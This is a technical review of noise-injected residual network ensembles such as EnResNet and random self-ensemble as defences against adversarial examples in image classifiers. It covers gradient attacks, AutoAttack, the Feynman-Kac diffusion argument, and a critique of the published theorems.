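# Averaging over noise-injected residual networks as a defence against adversarial examples

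## Adversarial examples, residual networks and what can be averaged

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures but badly on pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool them. One family of defences adds random noise inside the network and averages the outputs of several noisy runs or several noisy networks. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) proposed the best-known version, EnResNet, in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, and reported higher accuracy than a single network on both altered and unaltered images. More recently, *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports that noise shaped to match the effect of altered inputs protects better than unshaped noise,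 and that the benefit depends on the noise strength and the layer.

### Small changes to an image

*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a bagel next to an altered copy that looks identical to a person but that a neural network labels a piano. The altered copy is an adversarial example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) formally defines x' as an adversarial example for the image x if the distance between them is small and the predicted class of x' differs from the true class of x.

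The size of a change to an image is commonly measured in two ways. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker's perturbation budget is the largest distance allowed. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 and are usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 levels. Most of the relevant experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Changing all of them by the full 8 levels gives an l2 distance of about 1.74. A typical l2 budget for the same photographs is 0.5, which allows less change in total but lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels.

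*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear unit to explain why a change of 8 levels out of 255 can matter. The unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. This growth can be large even when ε is small, because n can be very large. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 96m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically change the sum by less than 2m if the weights are all of similar size. This difference is one reason to doubt that plain noise could replace an attacker during training.

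Two accuracy figures describe a defence. Clean accuracy, which some papers call natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. A better attack can lower robust accuracy, so a measured value is only an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack.

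Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. For a random defence, Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the values the network will draw. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs.

### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

Training a network adjusts its weights θ to lower a loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the true class y a low probability. A gradient attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise the same loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image contains one number per pixel value, and the attacker raises the pixel value if that number is positive and lowers it if negative.

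The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in one step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This is the best possible move if the loss is a straight slope within the budget. In a deep network the slope changes along the way, so iterated FGSM (IFGSM) takes shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵐ⁾ = Clip( x⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾, y)) )

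Clipping moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Wang and colleagues use ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 20 steps, an attack known as IFGSM20. A pixel value that starts at level 100 moves to 102 or 98 in the first step. If the sign stays positive, the value reaches 108 after four steps and stops there. If the sign flips later, it can fall as far as 92. Twenty steps are enough to cross the allowed range twice, so later steps can reverse early ones that turn out badly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common name in this literature, is in practice the same procedure, usually with a random starting point inside the budget.

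The choice of attack can change a network's measured robustness by about ten percentage points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With a budget of 8 levels, the same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

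That network came from adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues write as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that most increases the loss on an image. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the average of these losses low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training program runs a gradient attack on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked copies. For EnResNet the attack has ten steps, so each weight update takes many times more computation than in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack could fail and predict one fixed class for every image, while larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss.

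Adversarial training is the natural baseline for any new defence because it has survived where others have not. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven of them worked by spoiling the attacker's gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially. The remaining two of the nine defences were both forms of adversarial training.

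### Residual blocks and random gradients

The networks in question are residual networks, or ResNets. In a plain network each group of layers replaces its input with something new. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had each group compute a correction F(x) and add it to the input:

y = x + F(x)

This unit is a residual block. The direct path that carries x forward is an addition with no weights, so it adds no parameters. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design because they had found that very deep plain networks fitted even their training data worse than shallower ones. When a block has nothing useful to add, training only needs to push F towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy the input through several layers. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of a plain network from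 27.94% to 28.54% but lowered that of a residual network from 27.88% to 25.03%. The number in a name such as ResNet20 is the number of layers.

EnResNet adds Gaussian noise to the output of every block, so that x becomes x + F(x) + noise. A draw is one random sample of all the noise in the network, which determines one noisy copy of it. Each run uses a new draw, so the same image gets different scores each time.

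So do the gradients, and this upsets a gradient attack. An attacker who computes the gradient on a single draw learns how to fool that noisy copy, but the network will make fresh draws when it classifies the finished image. As Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, put the threat model, a single perturbation has to work across independent draws. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT): at each step, compute the gradient on K draws z₁, …, z_K and follow the average,

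g = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(x, zₖ), y)

The technique of averaging gradients over random draws comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), where a 3D-printed object had to stay misclassified as viewpoint and lighting varied at random. Athalye and colleagues applied it to random defences. Suppose that three draws give gradients of +3, −1 and +1 for one pixel value. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the value, but an attacker who saw only the second draw would lower it.

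Ye and colleagues give the mean squared error of the estimate as V/K, where V is the variance of the gradient across draws and K is the number of draws. The typical error is therefore proportional to 1/√K. With five draws, the number Wang and colleagues used, it is 45% of the single-draw error, and with twenty it is 22%. Whether either is good enough depends on how large V is compared with the average gradient. When gradients from different draws point in nearly unrelated directions, an attacker who uses a modest K can end up following mostly noise.

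### AutoAttack

Researchers who test their own defence choose the attack, its step size and its number of steps, and they can unintentionally choose badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

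Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. One uses the ordinary training loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between class scores. The ratio helps because the ordinary loss can have a gradient of practically zero when the network is very confident, which gives the attack no useful direction. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. On 49 non-random models from published defences, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten points in 13. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test for any new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

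Randomized classifiers need a modified version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein average each gradient over 20 draws of the noise, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. They leave out FAB, whose images lie so close to the border between two classes that new noise can restore the correct label.

### Three things called an ensemble

Papers on this subject use "ensemble" for constructions that differ in what they average and what they cost.

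*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) proposes random self-ensemble (RSE). RSE adds noise before each convolution layer (a layer that scans the image with small filters), runs the image through the network several times with fresh noise, adds up the class probabilities and picks the class with the highest total. Because the noisy copies share one set of weights, RSE can use any number of them with the memory of a single network. In practice the benefit levelled off at about ten copies.

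An ensemble in the older sense consists of several networks, each with its own weights and no injected noise. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this early on with twelve networks trained on handwritten digits. Averaging these networks gave essentially no protection. An FGSM attack on the whole ensemble produced an error rate of 91.1%, compared with 89.4% for a similar single network.

An EnResNet with several members averages over both weights and noise. En5ResNet20 has five members, each a 20-layer ResNet with its own weights and its own noise in every block. The five are trained together on the loss of their combined output, and their prediction is the average of one noisy output from each. En1ResNet20, which appears in the same experiments, is a single noisy network, so its predictions involve no averaging.

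The arithmetic of averaging is the same in all three cases. Suppose a picture shows a cat, the only other class is dog, and three draws give "cat" probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 1.7/3, or about 0.57, so the prediction is cat. A classifier that used a single draw would predict cat on the first and third draws and dog on the second, so it would be right two times in three. A majority vote also gives cat here, but it can give a different answer from the average. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is still about 0.57, but the majority vote is dog. This difference matters later because randomized smoothing, a related method with provable guarantees, counts votes.

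If an attacker's change to the picture lowers only the first probability, from 0.7 to 0.6, the average falls to 0.53 and the answer stays right. If it lowers all three by 0.1, the average falls to 0.47 and the answer is wrong. Averaging therefore protects against changes that lower the probability for only some copies, but it does little against a change that lowers it for all of them, which is what an attacker using EOT looks for.

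### Where a measured gain can come from

When a noisy ensemble has higher robust accuracy than one plain network, the difference may come from noise during training, averaging at test time, extra parameters, an attack that was too weak, or a combination of these.

Training with noise changes the weights, and any benefit from that change should remain when the noise is off at test time. Goodfellow and colleagues found little such benefit in their digit experiments. Training with two kinds of random pixel noise left the error under FGSM at 86.2% and 90.4%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Liu and colleagues, who added noise inside the layers, got their best results with noise in both training and testing. With noise only at test time, accuracy fell to near 20% before any attack. In 2026, Ye and colleagues separated the effects of noise in training and at test time more clearly.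 They added small trainable modules to an adversarially trained network and trained only those modules, with noise on the input image. Under AutoAttack, the resulting network's accuracy was 69.99% with the noise on at test time and 37.38% with it off, compared with 46.99% for the original network. The new weights were less robust on their own, so the whole gain depended on noise at test time. Averaging cannot explain the gain, because the system makes each prediction from a single noise draw. Either it is really harder to find one image that fools the network across many draws, or the attack estimated the gradients poorly. In the version without an extra image filter, measured accuracy fell as the attack averaged over more draws, which suggests that poor gradient estimates explain at least some of the gain.

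Averaging at test time can be tested more directly, by keeping the weights fixed, increasing the number of draws and checking whether accuracy rises. Its effect is harder to isolate in EnResNet, because each added member adds weights as well as a draw. A ResNet20 has about 0.27 million parameters, so five have about 1.35 million, roughly twice as many as a single ResNet44. Given what Mądry and colleagues found about network size, some gain from the extra parameters would be unsurprising, so the fair comparison is with a single network of equal size.

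The apparent benefit of noise can come entirely from testing it with a weak attack. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested parametric noise injection, a defence that adds noise of learned strength to a network's weights, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They used adversarially trained 50-layer ResNets on 100 ImageNet classes, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Under ordinary ten-step PGD, the noise raised robust accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise (EOT), the noisy network scored 44.50%, below the network without noise. The defence had earlier passed a widely used checklist of five warning signs for spoiled gradients, so Popovic and colleagues conclude that the checklist is not enough and that tests of random defences should include EOT.

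## From a residual network to an average over noisy copies: the diffusion argument

The noise and averaging in EnResNet both come from one argument about differential equations. Bao Wang and colleagues treat a residual network as a simulation of moving points, trace its sensitivity to small changes back to how these points drift apart, and add diffusion to counter this. They then use noisy networks as a practical way to compute the effect of the diffusion.

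### Residual blocks as small steps in time

A differential equation dx/dt = v(x, t) gives the velocity v of a moving point for every position x and time t. The simplest way to follow the point on a computer is Euler's method, which evaluates v at the current position, moves the point in a straight line for a short time Δt, and repeats:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · v(x(t), t)

A residual block turns x into x + F(x), which is the same step if F = Δt · v. For a network with L blocks, Δt = 1/L, so the image enters at time 0 and leaves the last block at time 1. A ResNet20 has nine blocks, each covering one ninth of the time. The final layer converts x(1) into class probabilities with f(x) = softmax(w₀ · x), where softmax rescales scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

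The network matches the equation only loosely, for two reasons. A moving point keeps the same number of coordinates, but the data in a ResNet change dimension. In the usual ResNet20 for CIFAR-10, the first layer expands the 3,072 pixel values to 16,384 numbers, and later blocks cut these to 8,192 and then 4,096. Bao Wang and colleagues make the comparison "without considering dimensional consistency". Nine steps can also be too few to approximate the solution well. If v = 5x in one dimension, the exact solution multiplies the starting value by e⁵, or about 148, while nine Euler steps multiply it by (1 + 5/9)⁹, or about 53. Theorems about the differential equation therefore describe an idealised network, and there is no estimate of how much it differs from the real one.

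### The classifier as a function carried along paths

The differential equation follows one image at a time. To describe the classifier as a whole, let u(x, t) be the probability of some class, say "cat", that a point will end up with if it is at position x at time t. As the point moves along its path, its end point stays the same, and so does u. By the chain rule, this means

∂u/∂t + v · ∇u = 0, with u(x, 1) = f(x)

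where ∇u is the gradient of u with respect to position. This is a transport equation. It also describes dye in a river if the dye does not spread: the water carries each drop along, and the colour of the drop never changes. At time 1, u is only the simple final layer. At time 0 it is the complete classifier, from image to probability. Training amounts to finding a velocity field v that gives u(xᵢ, 0) the correct value at every training image xᵢ.

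Transport moves the values of f around but does not blend them. Where v pulls neighbouring points apart, very different values of f can end up next to each other in u(x, 0). Take v = 5x again, with two classes and f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The slope of f is never more than 0.25, but the complete classifier is f(148x), which has a slope of 37 at zero. An attacker who adds 8/255 to x = −4/255 raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.91. Bao Wang and colleagues call such a function irregular and attribute the vulnerability of ResNets to this irregularity.

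By itself, this mostly restates the problem, since a network whose confident answers can flip after a small change must have a steep output somewhere. The equation attributes the steepness to the stretching by v over all the blocks, and it suggests a remedy.

### Adding diffusion

Real dye also spreads. Bao Wang and colleagues add a term for this, which gives the convection-diffusion equation:

∂u/∂t + v · ∇u + ½σ²Δu = 0, with u(x, 1) = f(x)

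The Laplacian Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in all d coordinates. It is positive where u lies below the average of its surroundings and negative where u lies above it. When the equation is solved from time 1 back to time 0, the new term pulls u towards its local average, and σ sets how strongly. In a two-dimensional simulation with random velocities and a random f, the solution grew smoother as σ increased from 0 to 0.01 and then to 0.1. This smoothing might also reduce accuracy on clean images, so the choice of σ is a compromise.

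Smoothing can remove small pockets of error. Suppose that v = 0, σ = 0.1, and a classifier on a line outputs "cat" with certainty everywhere except in a strip of width 0.05, where it outputs "dog". Diffusion replaces the value at each point with an average of nearby values, weighted by a normal distribution of standard deviation 0.1. Even at the middle of the strip, only 20% of the weight falls on "dog", so the output becomes "cat" throughout the strip, and an attacker can no longer cause an error by moving an input into it.

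By contrast, diffusion leaves a long, even boundary between two classes in place but makes the classifier less confident near it. In the example with v = 5x, diffusion with σ = 0.1 lowers the slope at zero from 37 to about 12. The same change of 8/255 now moves the probability from 0.32 to 0.68 instead of from 0.09 to 0.91, but the answer still flips at exactly the same place. A smaller gradient therefore does not prove greater robustness. An attack fails only if it changes the probabilities by less than the lead of the top class, and diffusion can shrink that lead along with the gradient.

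### An average over noisy paths

Nobody can solve the equation on a grid in thousands of dimensions, because even ten grid points per coordinate would mean 10³⁰⁷² points for a CIFAR-10 image. The Feynman-Kac formula replaces the grid by an average over random paths. To see why it works, let a point at position x take one short step with noise:

x′ = x + Δt · v + σ√Δt · z

where each coordinate of z is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Expand u(x′, t + Δt) around (x, t) and average over z. The terms with a single z vanish because z has mean zero, and the squared terms contribute half of their second derivatives:

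E[u(x′, t + Δt)] = u(x, t) + Δt · (∂u/∂t + v · ∇u + ½σ²Δu) + smaller terms

The bracket is the left-hand side of the convection-diffusion equation, so it is zero. Along a noisy path u goes up and down, but on average it stays the same. Repeating the step until time 1 gives the Feynman-Kac formula for an image x̂:

u(x̂, 0) = E[ f(x(1)) | x(0) = x̂ ]

The smoothed classifier is thus the average output of a noisy network that starts from x̂. Each run of the network gives one sample of the output, and the mean of n runs estimates the average with standard error s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the output across runs. The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula.

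Zuoqiang Shi, one of Bao Wang's co-authors, and other colleagues later looked for a reason to prefer this equation over other ways of smoothing. In *An Axiomatized PDE Model of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), they treat a network as an operation that turns the final layer f into the complete classifier. They assume that the operation preserves order (if f is nowhere above g, the network built on f is nowhere above the one built on g), works layer by layer, is linear in f, and changes smoothly with position and time. They prove that every such operation solves a convection-diffusion equation. A plain ResNet meets these assumptions with no diffusion, so the theorem allows diffusion but gives no reason to add it.

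The theorem also does not specify the kind of noise. Wang, Bao and Shi (2024), in *Convection-Diffusion Equation*, derive a diffusion term for dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. The strength of this term varies with the size of the block's correction. They describe randomized smoothing, which adds noise only to the image, as ordinary transport plus a separate period of diffusion.

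### The EnResNet algorithm

EnResNet puts noise into every block:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(xₗ) + σₗ · zₗ, with σₗ = a · √Var(xₗ + F(xₗ))

The noise in a block is a fixed fraction a of the standard deviation of the block's output, so training cannot make the noise negligible simply by making all the outputs larger. This scaling departs from the equation, where σ is a single constant.

The noise also differs from the equation in scale. Variances of independent noise add, so an equation with strength σ corresponds to noise of σ√Δt in each block, as Tangjun Wang and colleagues write. The EnResNet formula has no factor √Δt. Bao Wang and colleagues trained with σ = 0.1 and elsewhere describe 0.1 as the standard deviation of the injected noise. If that is the noise per block, the variance over nine blocks is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and the matching equation has σ = 0.3. If 0.1 is instead the σ of the equation, each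 block should receive noise of only 0.033. The first reading fits the text better, but the theorems below include numbers for both readings.

Adversarial training then treats the ensemble as a single network. The attack starts from a random change of up to 8/255 in every pixel value and takes ten steps of 2/255 each against the current ensemble. Training uses the loss of the averaged output to update the weights of all members together.

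The Feynman-Kac formula requires averaging probabilities after the softmax. In an extension with members of different depths, Bao Wang and colleagues instead combine the raw scores before the softmax, with weights learned during training. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose three equally weighted members give "cat" a lead over "dog" of 5, −2 and −2 in raw score. The average lead is +0.33, so averaging the scores gives "cat". The probabilities of "cat" are 0.99, 0.12 and 0.12, which average to 0.41, so averaging the probabilities gives "dog".

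### Theorem 1: a bound without its constants

Bao Wang and colleagues support the argument with two theorems. They take Theorem 1 from a 1968 monograph on equations of this type. It covers a velocity field v whose rate of change has a finite limit (a Lipschitz function), a final layer f whose values stay within a finite range, and noise with 0 < σ ≤ 1. For any small change δ to the input,

|u(x + δ, 0) − u(x, 0)| ≤ C · (‖δ‖₂ / σ)^α

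Here ‖δ‖₂ is the l2 length of the change and α is some positive number. The constant C depends on the dimension d and the largest values of |f| and |v|. The paper gives no value for C or α.

This theorem is useful because C does not depend on the gradient of v. A velocity field can be small everywhere and still vary so rapidly that it drives neighbouring points apart. Diffusion limits the steepness of the classifier however rapidly v varies, and there is no comparable limit without it.

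At the budgets in the experiments, however, the bound guarantees nothing. A budget of 8/255 allows an l2 length of 1.74, so ‖δ‖₂/σ is 17.4 for σ = 0.1 and 5.8 for σ = 0.3. In the easiest case, v = 0 and the final layer jumps from 0 to 1 across a plane. Diffusion with σ = 0.3 smooths the jump, but a change of length 1.74 straight across the plane still takes u from 0.002 to 0.998. Adding a current parallel to the plane, however fast, would not alter this result, so C has to be large enough to cover it. The right-hand side is therefore at least 0.996 whatever C and α are, which is uninformative because a probability can change by at most 1. For the smaller l2 budget of 0.5, the worst case with σ = 0.3 is still a change of 0.60.

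Tangjun Wang and colleagues did compute explicit constants, for a simplified model in which transport and diffusion happen in separate periods. That model corresponds to noise on the image and not to noise in every block. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the prediction cannot change within an l2 radius of

R = σ(p_A − p_B) / √(2d)

With d = 3,072, σ² = 0.2 as in their experiments, and a lead of 0.8, R is about 0.0046, nearly 400 times smaller than 1.74. Most of this weakness comes from the method of proof, which bounds the length of the whole gradient by the average length of a noise vector. That length grows with √d, and the resulting bound for CIFAR-10 is 39/σ. Bounding the slope in one direction at a time gives 0.28/σ in any number of dimensions.

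### Theorem 2 and its proof

Theorem 2 bounds the gradient of the smoothed function directly. It concerns the equation run forward from a starting function u₀,

∂u/∂t + v · ∇u = ½σ²Δu, with u(x, 0) = u₀(x)

and gives the bound

‖∇u(·, 1)‖∞ ≤ e^(−σ²) · e^γ · (‖u₀‖∞ + ‖∇u₀‖∞)

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest value over all positions and γ depends on the gradient of v. Bao Wang and colleagues remark that a similar estimate holds for the network, where u₀ is the final layer and the equation runs backwards in time. In that case γ is the fastest rate at which v pulls neighbouring points apart. For v = 5x, γ is 5.

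Diffusion lowers the bound only through the factor e^(−σ²), which is close to one. For σ = 0.1 the factor is 0.990, so the noise lowers the bound by 1%. With noise of 0.1 in each of nine blocks, σ² is 0.09 and the factor is 0.914. The stretching enters through e^γ, which is 148 for γ = 5. Cancelling that factor would take a noise variance of σ² = 5, more than fifty times 0.09.

Even these figures are slightly too favourable, because the proof contains a slip. It follows the quantity

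w = (μu² + |∇u|²) · e^(−2λt)

and shows that its maximum cannot grow if one chooses the constants μ and λ suitably. Multiplying the equation by 2u gives

∂(u²)/∂t + v · ∇(u²) = ½σ²Δ(u²) − σ²|∇u|²

The printed line has σ²Δ(u²) − 2σ²|∇u|² on the right, which would be correct for an equation with σ²Δu instead of ½σ²Δu. The line for |∇u|² has the same extra factor of two. Wang and colleagues left both lines unchanged in a version dated 28 June 2019, and the main text of the conference paper states only Theorem 1. Tangjun Wang and colleagues also make a factor-of-two error in the 2023 paper, where they give σ²Δu as the diffusion term for noise injection. In the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues give the correct ½σ²Δu.

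With the correct coefficient, the maximum of w cannot grow as long as

λ ≥ 0 and λ + ½μσ² ≥ γ

and it follows that

‖∇u(·, 1)‖∞² ≤ e^(2λ) · (μ‖u₀‖∞² + ‖∇u₀‖∞²)

The published choice is μ = 1 and λ = γ − σ², which breaks the second condition. The smallest λ that satisfies it for μ = 1 is γ − ½σ², so the benefit of diffusion shrinks from e^(−σ²) to e^(−σ²/2). The latter is 0.995 for σ = 0.1 and 0.956 for σ = 0.3.

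The published proof omits the condition λ ≥ 0, which matters when the noise is strong. For example, with v = 0, σ = 2 and a long wave u₀ = sin(x/2) that fades out far away, the steepest slope after one unit of time is about 0.30, but the printed bound is 0.03. The theorem as stated is therefore false for large σ, though this does not affect noise of 0.1 or 0.3.

The same proof yields a much better result with a different choice of constants. Setting μ = 2γ/σ² allows λ = 0, and then

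‖∇u(·, 1)‖∞² ≤ (2γ/σ²) · ‖u₀‖∞² + ‖∇u₀‖∞²

The bound on the gradient no longer contains an exponential and grows only with √γ. In the example with v = 5x and σ = 0.1, subtracting ½ from u doesn't affect the equation, so the largest value of |u₀| is ½. The bound is then 15.8, compared with a true slope of about 12 and a slope of 37 without noise. For v = 10x, the bound is 22, while the slope without noise would be about 5,500. Diffusion limits the steepness that many stretching blocks can build up, and it does so far more effectively than Theorem 2 implies.

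This improved bound is still too weak to cover the attacks in the experiments. Suppose that γ is only 1, σ is 0.3, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1. The slope of each probability is then at most about 2.4. To erase the lead, an attacker has to lower the first probability and raise the second, each by 0.4, which takes an l2 change of at least 0.17. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.17 shifts each pixel value by 0.8 of a level, and the attacker may shift it by up to 8 levels. The estimate also assumes that the layer before the first block does not magnify the change. Bao Wang and colleagues do not report γ for trained ResNets, and it may be much larger than 1.

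### Noise without adversarial training, and smoothing without noise

Neither theorem refers to adversarial training. If diffusion of this strength were enough for robustness, a noisy network trained only on clean images should withstand some attacks. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, asked for more results on such networks. Bao Wang and colleagues found that these networks kept about 28% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack, but at most 0.03% under IFGSM20, even with five ensemble members. They cite the second result as evidence that the noise does not hide the gradients from an attacker. It is equally good evidence that noise of 0.1 protects very little on its own. This is consistent with the theorems, because their bounds depend on the velocity field, which adversarial training changes. Ordinary training can produce a field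 steep enough to overwhelm the diffusion.

Tangjun Wang and colleagues instead tested smoothing without test-time noise, averaging or adversarial training. They gave a ResNet18 an extra input for time and added a term to the training loss that penalised changes in the output over time that violated the diffusion equation. Computing a Laplacian exactly in 3,072 dimensions takes too much computation, so they estimated it from three nearby points along a random direction. They also required the network to label the training images correctly at both the start and the end of the diffusion.

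On CIFAR-10, the penalty with σ² = 0.2 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 17.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.18% to 88.54%. Halving the diffusion to σ² = 0.1 with the same penalty weight gave 11.11% under AutoAttack. Making the penalty forty times heavier at σ² = 0.2 gave 23.89% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 80.33%. The trained network is not random, so poor estimates of a random gradient cannot explain these figures. They support the claim that diffusion in the output improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. The effect is roughly half the robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues obtained from adversarial training, although the networks and attacks differ.

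### One network or several

The Feynman-Kac formula averages over noise for one velocity field, which means one set of weights, but each member of an EnResNet has its own weights. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) noted that the equation in Theorem 1 implies that "all ResNets in one single ensemble share weights", and raised the paper's score after the authors replied. In the final version, Bao Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the direct counterpart of the formula needs shared weights and explain the separate weights as a way to increase the model's capacity.

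With separate weights, each member i has its own velocity field vᵢ and its own smoothed classifier uᵢ. The output of En5ResNet20 estimates the average of u₁ to u₅ from a single draw for each. Bounds on the gradient carry over to this average, because an average of five functions cannot be steeper than the steepest of them. But the theory gives no reason to expect the average to be more robust than one member, and it does not cover training the members jointly.

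A second gap is that the theorems apply to the exact expectation, which a network using one or five draws only approximates. If the probability of "cat" has a standard deviation of 0.2 across draws, the average of five draws has a standard error of 0.09. A limit on how far an attacker can move the expectation therefore does not apply to any single prediction.

Sharing weights between the noisy copies closes the first gap and allows a direct test of the formula, because the only effect of extra noise draws is then to bring the prediction closer to the expectation. Bao Wang and colleagues added this test to the final paper. Going from one draw to five raised robust accuracy under IFGSM20 from 49.06% to 49.20%, while five networks with separate weights reached 51.48%. The averaging in the diffusion argument therefore accounts for 0.14 of the 2.42 percentage points that En5ResNet20 gains over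 a single noisy network.

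## Other explanations: regularisation, stability, and averaging against random choice

The diffusion argument accounts for little of the gain that Bao Wang and colleagues measured, so other explanations are possible. Training with noise may favour networks whose output changes less abruptly. Noise may also shrink an attacker's perturbation as it passes through the layers. And fooling several classifiers with one image may be harder than fooling just one.

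### Noise as a penalty during training

RSE draws fresh noise at every training step, so over many steps the training lowers the average of the loss over the noise. Liu and colleagues work out what this average contains. Let ℓ(ε) be the loss on one image when the noise layers add the numbers ε. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(ε) ≈ ℓ(0) + ε · ∇ℓ(0) + ½ εᵀHε

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise. For independent noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, averaging works as in the derivation of the Feynman-Kac formula. The gradient term vanishes and only the diagonal of H remains:

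E[ℓ(ε)] ≈ ℓ(0) + ½σ² · Tr(H)

The trace Tr(H), the sum of H's diagonal entries, is the Laplacian from the diffusion equation applied to the loss. Training with noise is therefore similar to training without noise but with a penalty on curvature.

Liu and colleagues argue for a stronger conclusion, that noise limits the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. They assume that the loss is convex, meaning it never curves downwards. The trace then lies between the largest entry of H and d times that entry, and they replace it with the Lipschitz constant. This step does not follow, because the Lipschitz constant concerns first derivatives and the trace concerns second derivatives. For example, the function 100x is convex and very steep, but its trace is zero. The convexity assumption is also wrong for deep networks. Where the loss curves downwards,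 the trace is negative, so training with noise encourages this curvature instead of penalising it.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, reach a penalty on steepness without assuming that the network is convex. Noise in a hidden layer changes the raw class scores, and these change the loss. Following the two steps separately, they find that noise of variance σₖ² in each layer k adds

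R = ½ Σₖ σₖ² · Tr(Jₖᵀ H Jₖ)

to the loss, averaged over the training images, plus a remainder. Jₖ holds the first derivatives of the scores with respect to the values in layer k. H now holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, this H has no negative curvature in any direction, so R is never negative. With two classes and noise in one layer, it becomes

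R = ½σ² · p(1 − p) · ‖∇s‖²

where s is the lead of one class over the other in raw score, ∇s is its gradient with respect to the noisy layer, and p is the probability of the leading class. Here the penalty does fall on a slope, as Liu and colleagues wanted.

The remainder includes the curvature of the network itself, and part of it grows with σ² just as R does, so only measurement can show whether R dominates. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, Camuto and colleagues found R larger than the remainder for every batch at the random starting weights, and larger on average over the first 100 training steps. They also trained networks on photographs of house numbers with R added to the loss in place of the noise. Their test loss followed nearly the same course as that of networks trained with real noise, which is better evidence that R captures most of the effect. None of these tests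 combined the noise with adversarial training.

For classification, they also give a simplified R, which keeps only the diagonal of H and is not equivalent to the original. Noise that raises all class scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged and adds nothing to the exact trace, but it does add to the simplified version.

Camuto and colleagues describe R as a penalty on high frequencies. The wave sin(ωx) has an average squared slope of ω²/2, so tripling a component's frequency multiplies its penalty by nine. When they trained networks to reproduce sums of sine waves, the networks with noise learned smoother functions than those without.

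The penalty is heaviest near the output because, by the chain rule, the derivative of a late layer enters the term for every earlier injection of noise. In an EnResNet with nine blocks, the final layer's derivative appears in all nine terms and the ninth block's in eight. The derivatives of the first block and the layer before it appear in none, because the noise enters only after them. An attacker's change can therefore grow in these early layers without any direct penalty.

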